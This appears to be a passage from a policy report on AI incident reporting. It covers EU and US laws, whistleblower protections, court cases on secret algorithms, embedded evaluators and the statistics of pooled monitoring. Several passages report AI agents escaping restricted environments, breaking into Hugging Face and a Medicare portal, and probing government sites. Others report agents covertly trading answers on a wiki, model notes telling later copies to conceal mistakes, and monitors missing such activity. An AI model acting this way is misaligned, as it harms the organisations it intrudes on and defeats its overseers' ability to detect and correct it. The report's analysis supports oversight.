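Published sources disagree on when Articles 72 and 73 take effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, while Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, gives December 2027 and August 2028. The amended text postpones the chapter that defines high-risk systems but doesn't mention the chapter that contains the reporting duty. Read literally, the text has required developers of high-risk systems to report incidents since August 2026, but the rules that make a system high-risk don't yet apply, so there is nothing to report on. The central bank's dates are therefore more useful.

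The high-risk rules will cover a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The bank could therefore run a lending system bought in November 2027 for years without these duties, as long as its design didn't change significantly. A system built on a general-purpose model seems unlikely to go unchanged for that long, because developers retire old models.

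### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are already in force. Those whose models could cause large-scale harm must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

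The code requires developers of the riskiest models to bring in qualified independent evaluators before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. A developer could meet the search requirement with a public call open for 20 business days. After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including versions with fewer safeguards.

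These evaluators also get some of the legal protection that researchers asked for in the 2024 safe harbour proposal. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse customers' data or endanger the public, and they must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure may not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, but the delay can be longer if publishing the findings would increase the risk.

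This protects evaluators whom the developer has accepted better than the vendor terms do. It does less for everyone else, because the developer publishes the criteria and chooses among the applicants. A doctoral student with an ordinary account still works under the ordinary terms. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made voluntary commitments about embedded evaluators, which offer deeper access to fewer people.

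The code also requires developers to give the AI Office detailed information about their models, including how they use them internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock et al., 2026) points out that neither this rule nor California's specifies which information about internal use should become public. Under the code, developers publish a summary of their safety documents, with sensitive passages removed, where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

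### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful ones, and put most duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Kwon and Casper compared the two laws in January 2026, before New York made its final amendments.

| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
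|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Internal use of models | Regular confidential summaries of risk, normally quarterly | Quarterly summaries |
| Registration of developers | No | Yes |
| Protection for employees who report | Yes, for some safety staff | None, according to Kwon and Casper |
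| What the public sees | The developer's safety framework and reports on new models, with redactions; a yearly anonymised summary of incidents | The developer's safety framework, with redactions; yearly reports from the new office |

A 72-hour deadline involves officials while a problem may still be spreading, but a developer will rarely know the cause by then. A 15-day deadline allows a better report. Neither helps if the event falls outside the legal definition of an incident, and California's definition is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from a model that escapes control, theft of a model that leads to deaths or injuries, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. California defines catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.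 The 31 refunds would fall far below these thresholds.

Kwon and Casper's main criticism is that both states receive summaries of a developer's risk assessments without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. New York officials will learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which systems those companies run internally. In California, a developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years.

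Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, which comparable laws in California and New York do not. An auditor can check a developer's claims against its records, which an official reading a summary cannot do. The benefit to the public will depend on whether it can read the auditor's conclusions and on how the audit treats confidential evidence. METR's published November assessment of Anthropic, for example, left out most of its best evidence.

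These state laws cover developers and do not require a bank or hospital to report a fault in a model it uses. In California, such organisations can send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, as can any member of the public. Because these reports are voluntary, the bank's lawyer would face the same questions about the support engineer's remark as before. The US health records rule offers stronger protection, because it stops developers from enforcing confidentiality clauses of this kind against their customers.

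A report would not necessarily lead to a system being stopped. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of who may halt an AI system and on what evidence, found that American state laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but don't confer powers to interrupt a system. Of the forty laws and other instruments it surveyed worldwide, only seven contained binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explained what evidence must be preserved or when operation may resume. The EU is therefore unusual in requiring organisations to suspend their use of a high-risk system that is dangerous. Perez wants authorities and independent evaluators to have enforceable access to the evidence on which a decision to stop a system would rest.

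### Three months before a government heard

Reporting deadlines usually run from when someone discovers the problem, and discovery can take longer than the deadline. In June 2026 an OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and the Australian government was notified on 10 September.

The access came between 72 and 101 days before the notice, depending on the day in June, and the discovery came between 10 and 40 days before the notice. OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline by at least a week, since even a discovery on 31 August would have required notice by 3 September. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if the discovery came on or after 26 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the time between the access and its discovery, when nobody had anything to report.

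The state laws would probably not have applied anyway. California's law does not treat access to a portal as a catastrophe unless it leads to one, and a report would have gone to officials in Sacramento, not Canberra. Australia's data breach rules give an organisation 30 days to assess a suspected breach, but they apply to whoever holds the personal information. Here that was the Australian side, which could not assess a breach it didn't know about.

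Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion in July without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The first warning came from Hugging Face's own security staff. An organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion has to wait for the developer to search its logs, recognise what its agents did and decide whom to tell.

The Medicare case was not isolated. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) reviewed AI incidents from May to September 2026 and reported that agents had probed government data services after ordinary attempts to get data failed. An independent laboratory traced similar behaviour towards public data providers back to March. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their records include only behaviour that somebody observed and disclosed, so the records can't show how common such behaviour is.

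The delay need not have come from a contract between OpenAI and the Australian government, since an agent can reach organisations that never bought anything from its developer. These organisations have no vendor terms to negotiate and no support contact. A useful rule would require developers to notify any outside organisation whose systems their agents enter without permission, by a short deadline after discovering the entry, and to search their logs regularly so they find these entries sooner.

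### Employees who disclose despite an agreement

An employee may report a fault that neither the developer nor the user organisation has reported. She has usually signed a confidentiality agreement with her employer, but several laws limit what it can forbid.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting, and from retaliating against those who do. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. The protection would not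 cover a sales engineer who learned of the same danger, or a safety researcher who went to a newspaper.

Staff at user organisations also fall outside it and have to rely on more general laws. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The bank's employee could tell an official what the support engineer had said, provided she suspected that somebody had broken a law. But a model that ignores an instruction to stop may be dangerous even if nobody has broken a law. The immunity would not cover the one-page account she wrote for the incident database, because the charity that runs it is neither a government official nor a lawyer.

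The EU protects a wider group of whistleblowers. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects workers in private companies and public bodies, contractors, and suppliers' staff, and no agreement can waive their rights. They may report inside the organisation or directly to an authority. They can normally go public only after an authority has failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. An employee of the bank could therefore report the discriminatory lending system to an authority and disclose confidential details she reasonably thought necessary to reveal the breach.

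This protection is weaker for now because the directive protects reports of breaches, and the bank has no high-risk duties under the Act until December 2027. She might still rely on the directive's coverage of data protection, or on national law against discrimination. She would have less basis for protection if she reported the refund agent, since it is neither high-risk nor obviously unlawful.

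These laws are also limited on both sides of the Atlantic because they protect the individual who speaks, while it is the bank that signed the vendor's terms. It is less clear whether the developer could still bring a claim against the bank over its employee's disclosure. A cautious bank might therefore discourage its staff from reporting even when the law protects them, and an employee who knows her career depends on the bank may stay silent. A clause in vendor terms stating that protected reports by staff do not breach the contract would remove the bank's reason to discourage them, with little burden on the developer.

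### How courts have weighed a vendor's secrets

Trade secrets can also prevent people from finding out why an AI system's decision went against them. American courts have considered this mainly in cases where a public body made the decision, because the constitutional right to due process (a fair procedure) binds the government but not private companies such as banks.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. The judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit further crimes. It rated Loomis as high risk, and its developer treated the way it weighed his answers as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not contest a score he could not examine. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could check the report's inputs, which came from public records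 and his own answers, and that the score had not determined the sentence.

As a safeguard, the court required reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges that the method is proprietary, that the scores are based on groups of offenders and not on the individual, and that some studies had raised questions about bias against minorities. The warning gives judges a reason to be careful, but neither they nor the defendant can use it to find out whether a particular score is wrong. Checking the answers used to calculate a score would reveal an error in the criminal record, but not whether the formula gave that record too much weight.

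Houston's teachers had more success in court in 2017. The city's school district used a statistical model from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept the method secret, even from the district, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores with the access he had. The district also told teachers that it would not correct errors promptly, because changing one teacher's data required rerunning the whole analysis and could change everyone else's score.

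In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, the federal court let the due process claim go to trial because it found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its method. He wrote that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that the teachers could not independently test.

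The two rulings differ largely because of what the affected people could check and how much the score counted. Loomis could at least verify the inputs, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The teachers could verify almost nothing, and the score could cost them their jobs. Neither case required the vendor to disclose anything. The Houston remedy still put pressure on vendors, since a school district that can't lawfully use a secret score has good reason to buy one that outsiders can test. But the Houston ruling is narrow evidence, because it came from one trial court at an early stage and the case settled before a higher court reviewed it.

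European courts can balance disclosure against secrecy case by case. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU data protection law entitled her to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a copy of the algorithm would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she should see.

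That procedure would serve the bank's rejected loan applicants better than either American ruling, because a neutral party would examine the secret and the applicants would get a usable answer. It also applies to private companies. But each applicant has to bring her own case, and an explanation of one refusal does not show how often the system makes the same mistake with others.

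## How much a few authorised people can detect and report

Courts and authorities mostly deal with one case at a time, often months after the event. Authorised insiders do the daily work of noticing faults. They are the few people whose contracts let them see confidential material about an AI system's behaviour, and they may work for the user organisation, the developer or an evaluator. Banks and aircraft makers have relied on people in similar positions for decades, and their records show what such people can and cannot do.

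### Four tests

An authorised insider has to see enough to recognise a fault and trace its cause. She needs the full text of a session and some assurance that the records are complete, because she can't tell from the transcripts alone what went unrecorded. She also has to be independent, so that her pay and next job don't depend on giving a reassuring answer.

Somebody must combine an authorised person's findings with those from other organisations. She must also be free to take a finding past people who would prefer not to hear it, to someone who can stop the system or warn others.

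| Authorised insiders | Do they see enough? | Are they independent? | Can they combine findings? | May they escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user organisation's reviewers | Its own sessions, if it keeps logs; none of the developer's records | They work for the organisation they report on | No | To the developer; to authorities where the law requires or protects it |
| The developer's reviewers | Internal records, and flagged text from customers on standard retention | They work for the company that sells the system | Yes, but for some large customers only from alerts | To their managers; to authorities where the law requires or protects it |
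| Embedded evaluators | Many internal records, but little or nothing from customers | They have another employer, but the developer admits them | Only if they work at several developers and may compare them | To the developer, and to the public after redaction |

None of the three groups meets every criterion. The bank's reviewer sees only one bank. Only the developer's staff can look across hundreds of customers, but they also explain their employer's failures, and their first explanation can be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed break-ins by its models during security tests mainly to faults in the test set-up, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. Lemieux and Abouzeid recount that Anthropic concluded in September that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. To its credit, the company corrected itself, but for six weeks outsiders had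 only the milder explanation.

Embedded evaluators come closest to independence, but they depend on the developer to show them everything. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss the same problem between states that distrust each other. In one of their methods, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors check the register, for instance by re-running some of the work, and calculate whether the unexplained computing time is enough to hide a violation. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to do against a determined government. An evaluator inside a company could do a much cruder check by comparing the computing time the developer used with the time that monitored sessions account for, and publishing the gap as a percentage. Scher and Thiergart also rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as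 likely to be effective, which is a reason to object when a developer limits whom evaluators may talk to.

### A rare fault in fifty organisations

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on combining findings. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one session out of 100,000, such as an agent reporting that it has stopped while it keeps working. Fifty organisations each run 20,000 sessions of the model in a given period.

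The Poisson formula gives the probability of seeing a rare event a certain number of times. If λ is the expected number of events, the probability of exactly *k* is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!

The probability of seeing the event at least twice is what remains after subtracting the chances of seeing it never and seeing it once:

P(2 or more) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

At a rate of one fault per 100,000 sessions, an organisation that runs 20,000 sessions expects 0.2 faults, so its probability of seeing at least two is 1 − e^(−0.2) × 1.2, or about 1.75%. All fifty organisations together run a million sessions and expect ten faults, so the probability that they see at least two between them is 1 − e^(−10) × 11, or about 99.95%.

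| Whose records | Sessions | Expected faults | Never seen | Seen once | Seen twice or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | 20,000 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 16.4% | 1.75% |
| Ten organisations | 200,000 | 2 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 59.4% |
| Fifty organisations | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.045% | 99.95% |

On average, 41 of the fifty organisations never encounter the fault and eight encounter it once. Each of those eight has seen only one odd event, which its own software might have caused, and its supplier may never have heard of the problem. There is a 59% chance that at least one organisation sees the fault twice, but it has no way of knowing that others have seen it too. Even ten organisations sharing records would do far better than any one of them alone.

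These figures assume that staff recognise the fault each time it occurs, but the bank noticed its runaway refunds because an employee happened to be watching. If staff notice only one case in ten, the fifty organisations together record one case on average, and their chance of recording two or more cases drops from 99.95% to 26%.

The formula also assumes that the fault is equally likely in every session and that one occurrence doesn't make another more likely, but real faults cluster. A model may lose track of instructions only in long runs with hundreds of tool calls, so a bank with a large disputes department could see the fault repeatedly while a law firm never would. Combined records are still useful in such cases, because where the failures occur helps identify the cause. Ten failures at one bank suggest a problem in the bank's own code, whereas one failure at each of ten banks running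 different code suggests a problem in the model.

This differs from connecting related requests at a single organisation, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's scanning software does to find misuse. Software that compares only one customer's sessions with each other would miss the fault at nearly all of the fifty organisations.

### When only alert categories are shared

Under the newer arrangements for privacy-conscious customers, the developer receives alerts without the text, but it can still count them. Whether it can detect the fault from the count depends on which other alerts fall into the same category.

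Suppose the scanner files the fault under "agent exceeded its instructions", and one session in 5,000 produces an alert in that category for another reason, such as a badly worded instruction or a false alarm. A million sessions then produce about 200 alerts without the fault and 210 with it. A count of 200 typically varies by about 14 (its square root) by chance, so the total would reach 210 in roughly a quarter of periods even without the fault. The developer therefore cannot tell that anything is wrong, even though it has received all ten reports of the fault.

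A reviewer with the text of the ten sessions could compare them and notice that in each one the agent said it had stopped and then carried on. That pattern is the evidence, and a reviewer given only a category for each session would miss it.

Adding a few fields to each alert would recover much of the loss. Suppose each alert also gave the model version, the type of tool the agent was using and the length of the run, and that only one in twenty of the unrelated alerts matched the fault on all three. The developer would expect ten alerts with that combination but receive about twenty. When ten are expected, twenty or more arrive by chance only about 0.3% of the time. However, a developer that checked a hundred such combinations would have a 29% chance of at least one false lead, so an unusual count alone doesn't establish a fault, but it is a reason to ask the customers for more information.

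Extra fields in an alert reveal more about the customer. An alert about a two-hour run with a payment tool discloses more about a bank's business than one that gives only a category. If only one customer has a certain combination of values, the alert identifies that customer. Customers could reasonably agree to broad bands, such as "over one hour", in place of exact values.

If a scanner has no category for a fault, the fault never produces an alert, so no field in the alert can help. Organisations often run several companies' models for the same work, but nobody can add up alerts from two developers if each uses its own list of categories.

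### How much the monitors examined in 2026

Pooling also requires someone to examine the sessions. In 2026 developers often failed to examine their own internal activity, where no customer contract restricted them. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of the samples in the training runs behind two of the cases it disclosed. OpenAI also had no monitor on the models' reasoning during the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts found three incidents and missed a fourth, and its after-the-fact monitoring does not cover all use inside the company.

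A 20% sample works well for common behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in *n* samples and the monitor picks a random 20% of all samples, it catches at least one case with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 89% for ten cases and 99% for twenty. OpenAI's sample caught a common problem during the training of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Some copies of the model were writing notes for the next stage of their own task that included instructions to conceal mistakes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, gives OpenAI's figure that 2.15% of the monitored notes contained such instructions. OpenAI still took six weeks to notice. If an event happens only once, such as a single agent using a stolen password, a 20% sample has an 80% chance of missing it.

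Detected warnings did not always lead to action. A team at OpenAI observed problematic behaviour in late May, several weeks before the July attack, and reported it internally but did not get an adequate response. Hugging Face's security software correctly combined the early signs into one alert but gave it too low a priority to page the on-call staff. At that point, both organisations had the evidence but no reliable way to get it to somebody who would stop the activity.

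Of the records that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied, only a report from the UK's AI Security Institute gives the total number of runs, which outsiders need to calculate a rate. The institute's staff ran 122 security tests in July and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them (8%). They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the rate does not apply to ordinary use. But because the institute published the total, a later test under the same conditions could show whether the rate had fallen. Lemieux and Abouzeid argue that a reporting system should count the cases that safeguards contained as well as those that got through.

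OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that it now covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, along with all internal use of its programming agent, Codex. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers, including probes of the model's internal activity, investigative agents and human responders. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. In September it flagged a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Lemieux and Abouzeid add that responders must now pause any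 activity they cannot clear within half an hour.

The September case is the better evidence because the designers already knew about the July attack when they replayed it. All of these figures come from OpenAI and cover its own training, testing and staff, but only some customer use.

### Examiners inside banks

The teams that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigns to the largest American banks resemble embedded evaluators. Their examiners follow one bank for long periods, often from desks inside it, and can read nearly anything they ask for. After the 2008 financial crisis, New York Fed president William Dudley asked David Beim, a Columbia Business School professor, to find out why these teams had not done more to prevent it.

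Beim's 2009 report for the New York Fed, written with Christopher McCurdy, described a problem of culture more than of access. Staff said that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks and had been slow to look for problems or pursue them forcefully. Employees were afraid to contradict their superiors, and deciding by consensus weakened findings on the way up. One manager said he had seen examiners fall under their bank's influence within three weeks. The report was internal and became public only when the official inquiry into the financial crisis released it in 2011.

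The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including the lawyer Carmen Segarra, and placed her at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months and denied that the dismissal was connected to her finding. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings. A court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman.

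A less disputed case is that of JPMorgan Chase, where a trading unit lost about six billion dollars in 2012. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that New York examiners had recognised years earlier that the unit needed a thorough examination but had never carried one out. Around the same time, the Federal Reserve gave a committee in Washington more authority over the largest banks, partly so that it could compare them.

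These accounts rest on interviews, a contested dismissal and one inspector's review, so they cannot show how often closeness to a bank changed a finding. They do show that examiners can have nearly unlimited access and still fail to stay independent or to escalate problems. An evaluator's employer could address these failures cheaply by rotating staff between developers, giving dissenting team members a route around their own managers, and recording every dropped finding and the reason it was dropped.

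AI evaluators have more reason than bank examiners to stay on good terms with their hosts, because OpenAI and Anthropic can decline to renew an agreement, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away. However, METR can publish its conclusions and state that the developer removed some of the evidence, while the law keeps examiners' findings secret. Segarra had to make secret recordings to tell the public about the kind of disagreement that an embedded evaluator at Anthropic might be able to describe in a report.

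### Boeing's authorised staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, has far too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. In earlier decades the FAA appointed these employees individually, and they reported to the FAA. From 2009 Boeing ran its own unit of authorised staff, who reported to Boeing managers.

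Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push their noses down repeatedly. In its final report, published in September 2020, a US House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the authorised staff knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

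The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Among the authorised staff who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured what people felt and left out those who did not reply, but it is unusually direct evidence because Boeing asked the question itself, two years before the first crash.

Congress responded in 2020 with a law that gave the FAA a say over each authorised employee and forbade managers to interfere with them. In February 2024 an expert panel set up by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not removed the opportunities for retaliation. Managers could still affect an authorised employee's salary and layoff ranking.

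A user organisation's security analyst who investigates alerts and reports back to Anthropic is in a similar position, since her employer sets her pay. Boeing's experience is a strong warning about the rare case in which managers ordered the misuse, but it is less relevant to malfunctions. Boeing's engineers would have had to report a defect in their own company's product, whereas a bank whose agent ignores an instruction is reporting a defect in the developer's. The bank's reasons to stay silent are embarrassment and contract terms, but it will usually want the developer to fix the fault.

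The developer's own safety staff fit the comparison better when they assess a model their company is about to sell, but they do not formally act for any public authority. The FAA can refuse a certificate and has detailed standards for what counts as safe. Nobody has agreed on such standards for general AI models, so an authorised AI engineer would often have no rule to point to when a manager disagreed with her.

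### NASA's confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's. The same problem arises in the invented example, where each organisation sees a fault only once, so none of them sees the pattern.

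The FAA set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots hesitated to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked in much the same way ever since. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin attendant sends in an account of something that went wrong. Experienced aviation staff read it and may telephone the reporter for details. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the slip that identifies the reporter, and add many of the accounts to a public database. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA and others who can correct it. They also publish lessons for pilots in a monthly newsletter.

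The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish the people who file them, except for accidents and crimes, and it waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. People have sent in well over a million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

The volume of reports is good evidence that staff will disclose embarrassing facts if a trusted intermediary protects them. The effect on safety is harder to establish. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but engines, training and navigation have also improved, and there is no comparable country without such a system to compare against. NASA also warns that voluntary reports cannot be used to measure how often something happens, since nobody knows how many events go unreported.

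An intermediary of this kind could have helped the bank. The bank's employee would have sent in her one-page account, including the support engineer's remark. The intermediary would have removed the bank's name, kept the model's, and published the pattern once a second bank reported the same thing. Readers could not have told which bank had reported, so the account would not have revealed a business relationship that OpenAI's ban on public statements could cover.

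Several things would have to change first. The FAA could promise leniency because it had the power to punish. But the bank's lawyer fears a claim by the developer, which a regulator can't waive unless a law gives it the power. Even passing the engineer's remark to the intermediary could breach terms like OpenAI's. Developers could fix that by adding a sentence to their terms that names the intermediary as a permitted recipient.

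Material about AI systems is also harder to anonymise than pilots' reports. A pilot writes a page or two for the purpose, while an agent's log may contain thousands of words about customers, and readers could recognise some organisations from the work alone. An intermediary might therefore have to publish only its own summary. Reports would also leave out convincing errors, because an employee whose AI system invents a figure may never learn of it, whereas a pilot who descends too early usually finds out.

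### What outsiders found without any access

In September 2026, people with no agreement or legal powers found AI agents at work on public websites. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI had apparently given them a timed task of looking up information and allowed them to read the internet but not write on it. The agents found a way to write on the wiki and traded answers there. The site had kept its edit history, so the researchers could reconstruct pages moderators had deleted. They believe OpenAI employees discovered the activity in June, since it collapsed a day later. The public heard about it more than two months after that.

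The researchers published their data, and others extended it. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within a few hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was sharing sites that the original report had not mentioned. He had given the data to his own AI agent and told it to search for similar traces.

The largest such dataset comes from Transluce. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, released records of about 30,000 scans that appear to come from agents, dated from November 2025 to September 2026. The website urlquery.net opens a web address and checks it for security threats, and agents used it to reach pages they could not open directly. On 6 March, for example, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics requested them directly,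 then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. Cable and colleagues consider the evidence from that date onwards fairly strong and the evidence from November weaker. Even counting only from March, the records show agents at work at least two months before any previously known incident.

On three occasions in May and June, agents that had failed to get data by normal means tried to break into the site that held it. The targets were a university library in New Mexico, a public statistics service called Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* counts seven probes of the library, where the agents were trying to get a photograph. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded. In a follow-up a week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and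 Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) added two more failed attempts, which they found partly through a Portuguese web archive.

These researchers easily pass the tests of independence and escalation, and they combined records from several websites, which no single site's owner could have done. But they fail the test of seeing enough. The collusion.wiki team could not read the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI holds, or tell whether the task belonged to training or testing. Transluce linked two of the three break-in attempts to OpenAI based on shared targets, tactics and timing, and could not rule out successful attacks in scans that users had kept private. For two of the five entries on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page in October, the model and its operator were unknown. An unattributed finding can warn website owners, but it doesn't show which developer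 to contact.

The Australian incidents show how much the two views can differ. Transluce found a failed attempt on the health institute's site on 20 and 21 June, when agents also downloaded a public file from a server meant for testing. Two days earlier, Mint reports, an OpenAI model had reached non-public files in the Medicare portal, and the Australian authorities learned of this only from OpenAI. Outsiders had published the smaller incident in detail, with data that anyone could check, but the public had only what OpenAI and the government chose to disclose about the more serious one.

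Transluce will soon also work inside OpenAI, where it may not publish results about internal-only models. Its September findings concerned agents that OpenAI had not released as products, so it will have to keep its outside investigations clearly separate from what it learns inside the company. Otherwise, OpenAI could argue that Transluce used confidential knowledge to make a future discovery on a public website.

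OpenAI has accepted that outsiders need more than summaries. It wrote in September that decisions about the pace of AI development should draw on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. Searching public websites produces such evidence, but only about agents that go onto the open internet. The bank's refund agent never left the payment system it had permission to use, so volunteers would have found no trace of it.
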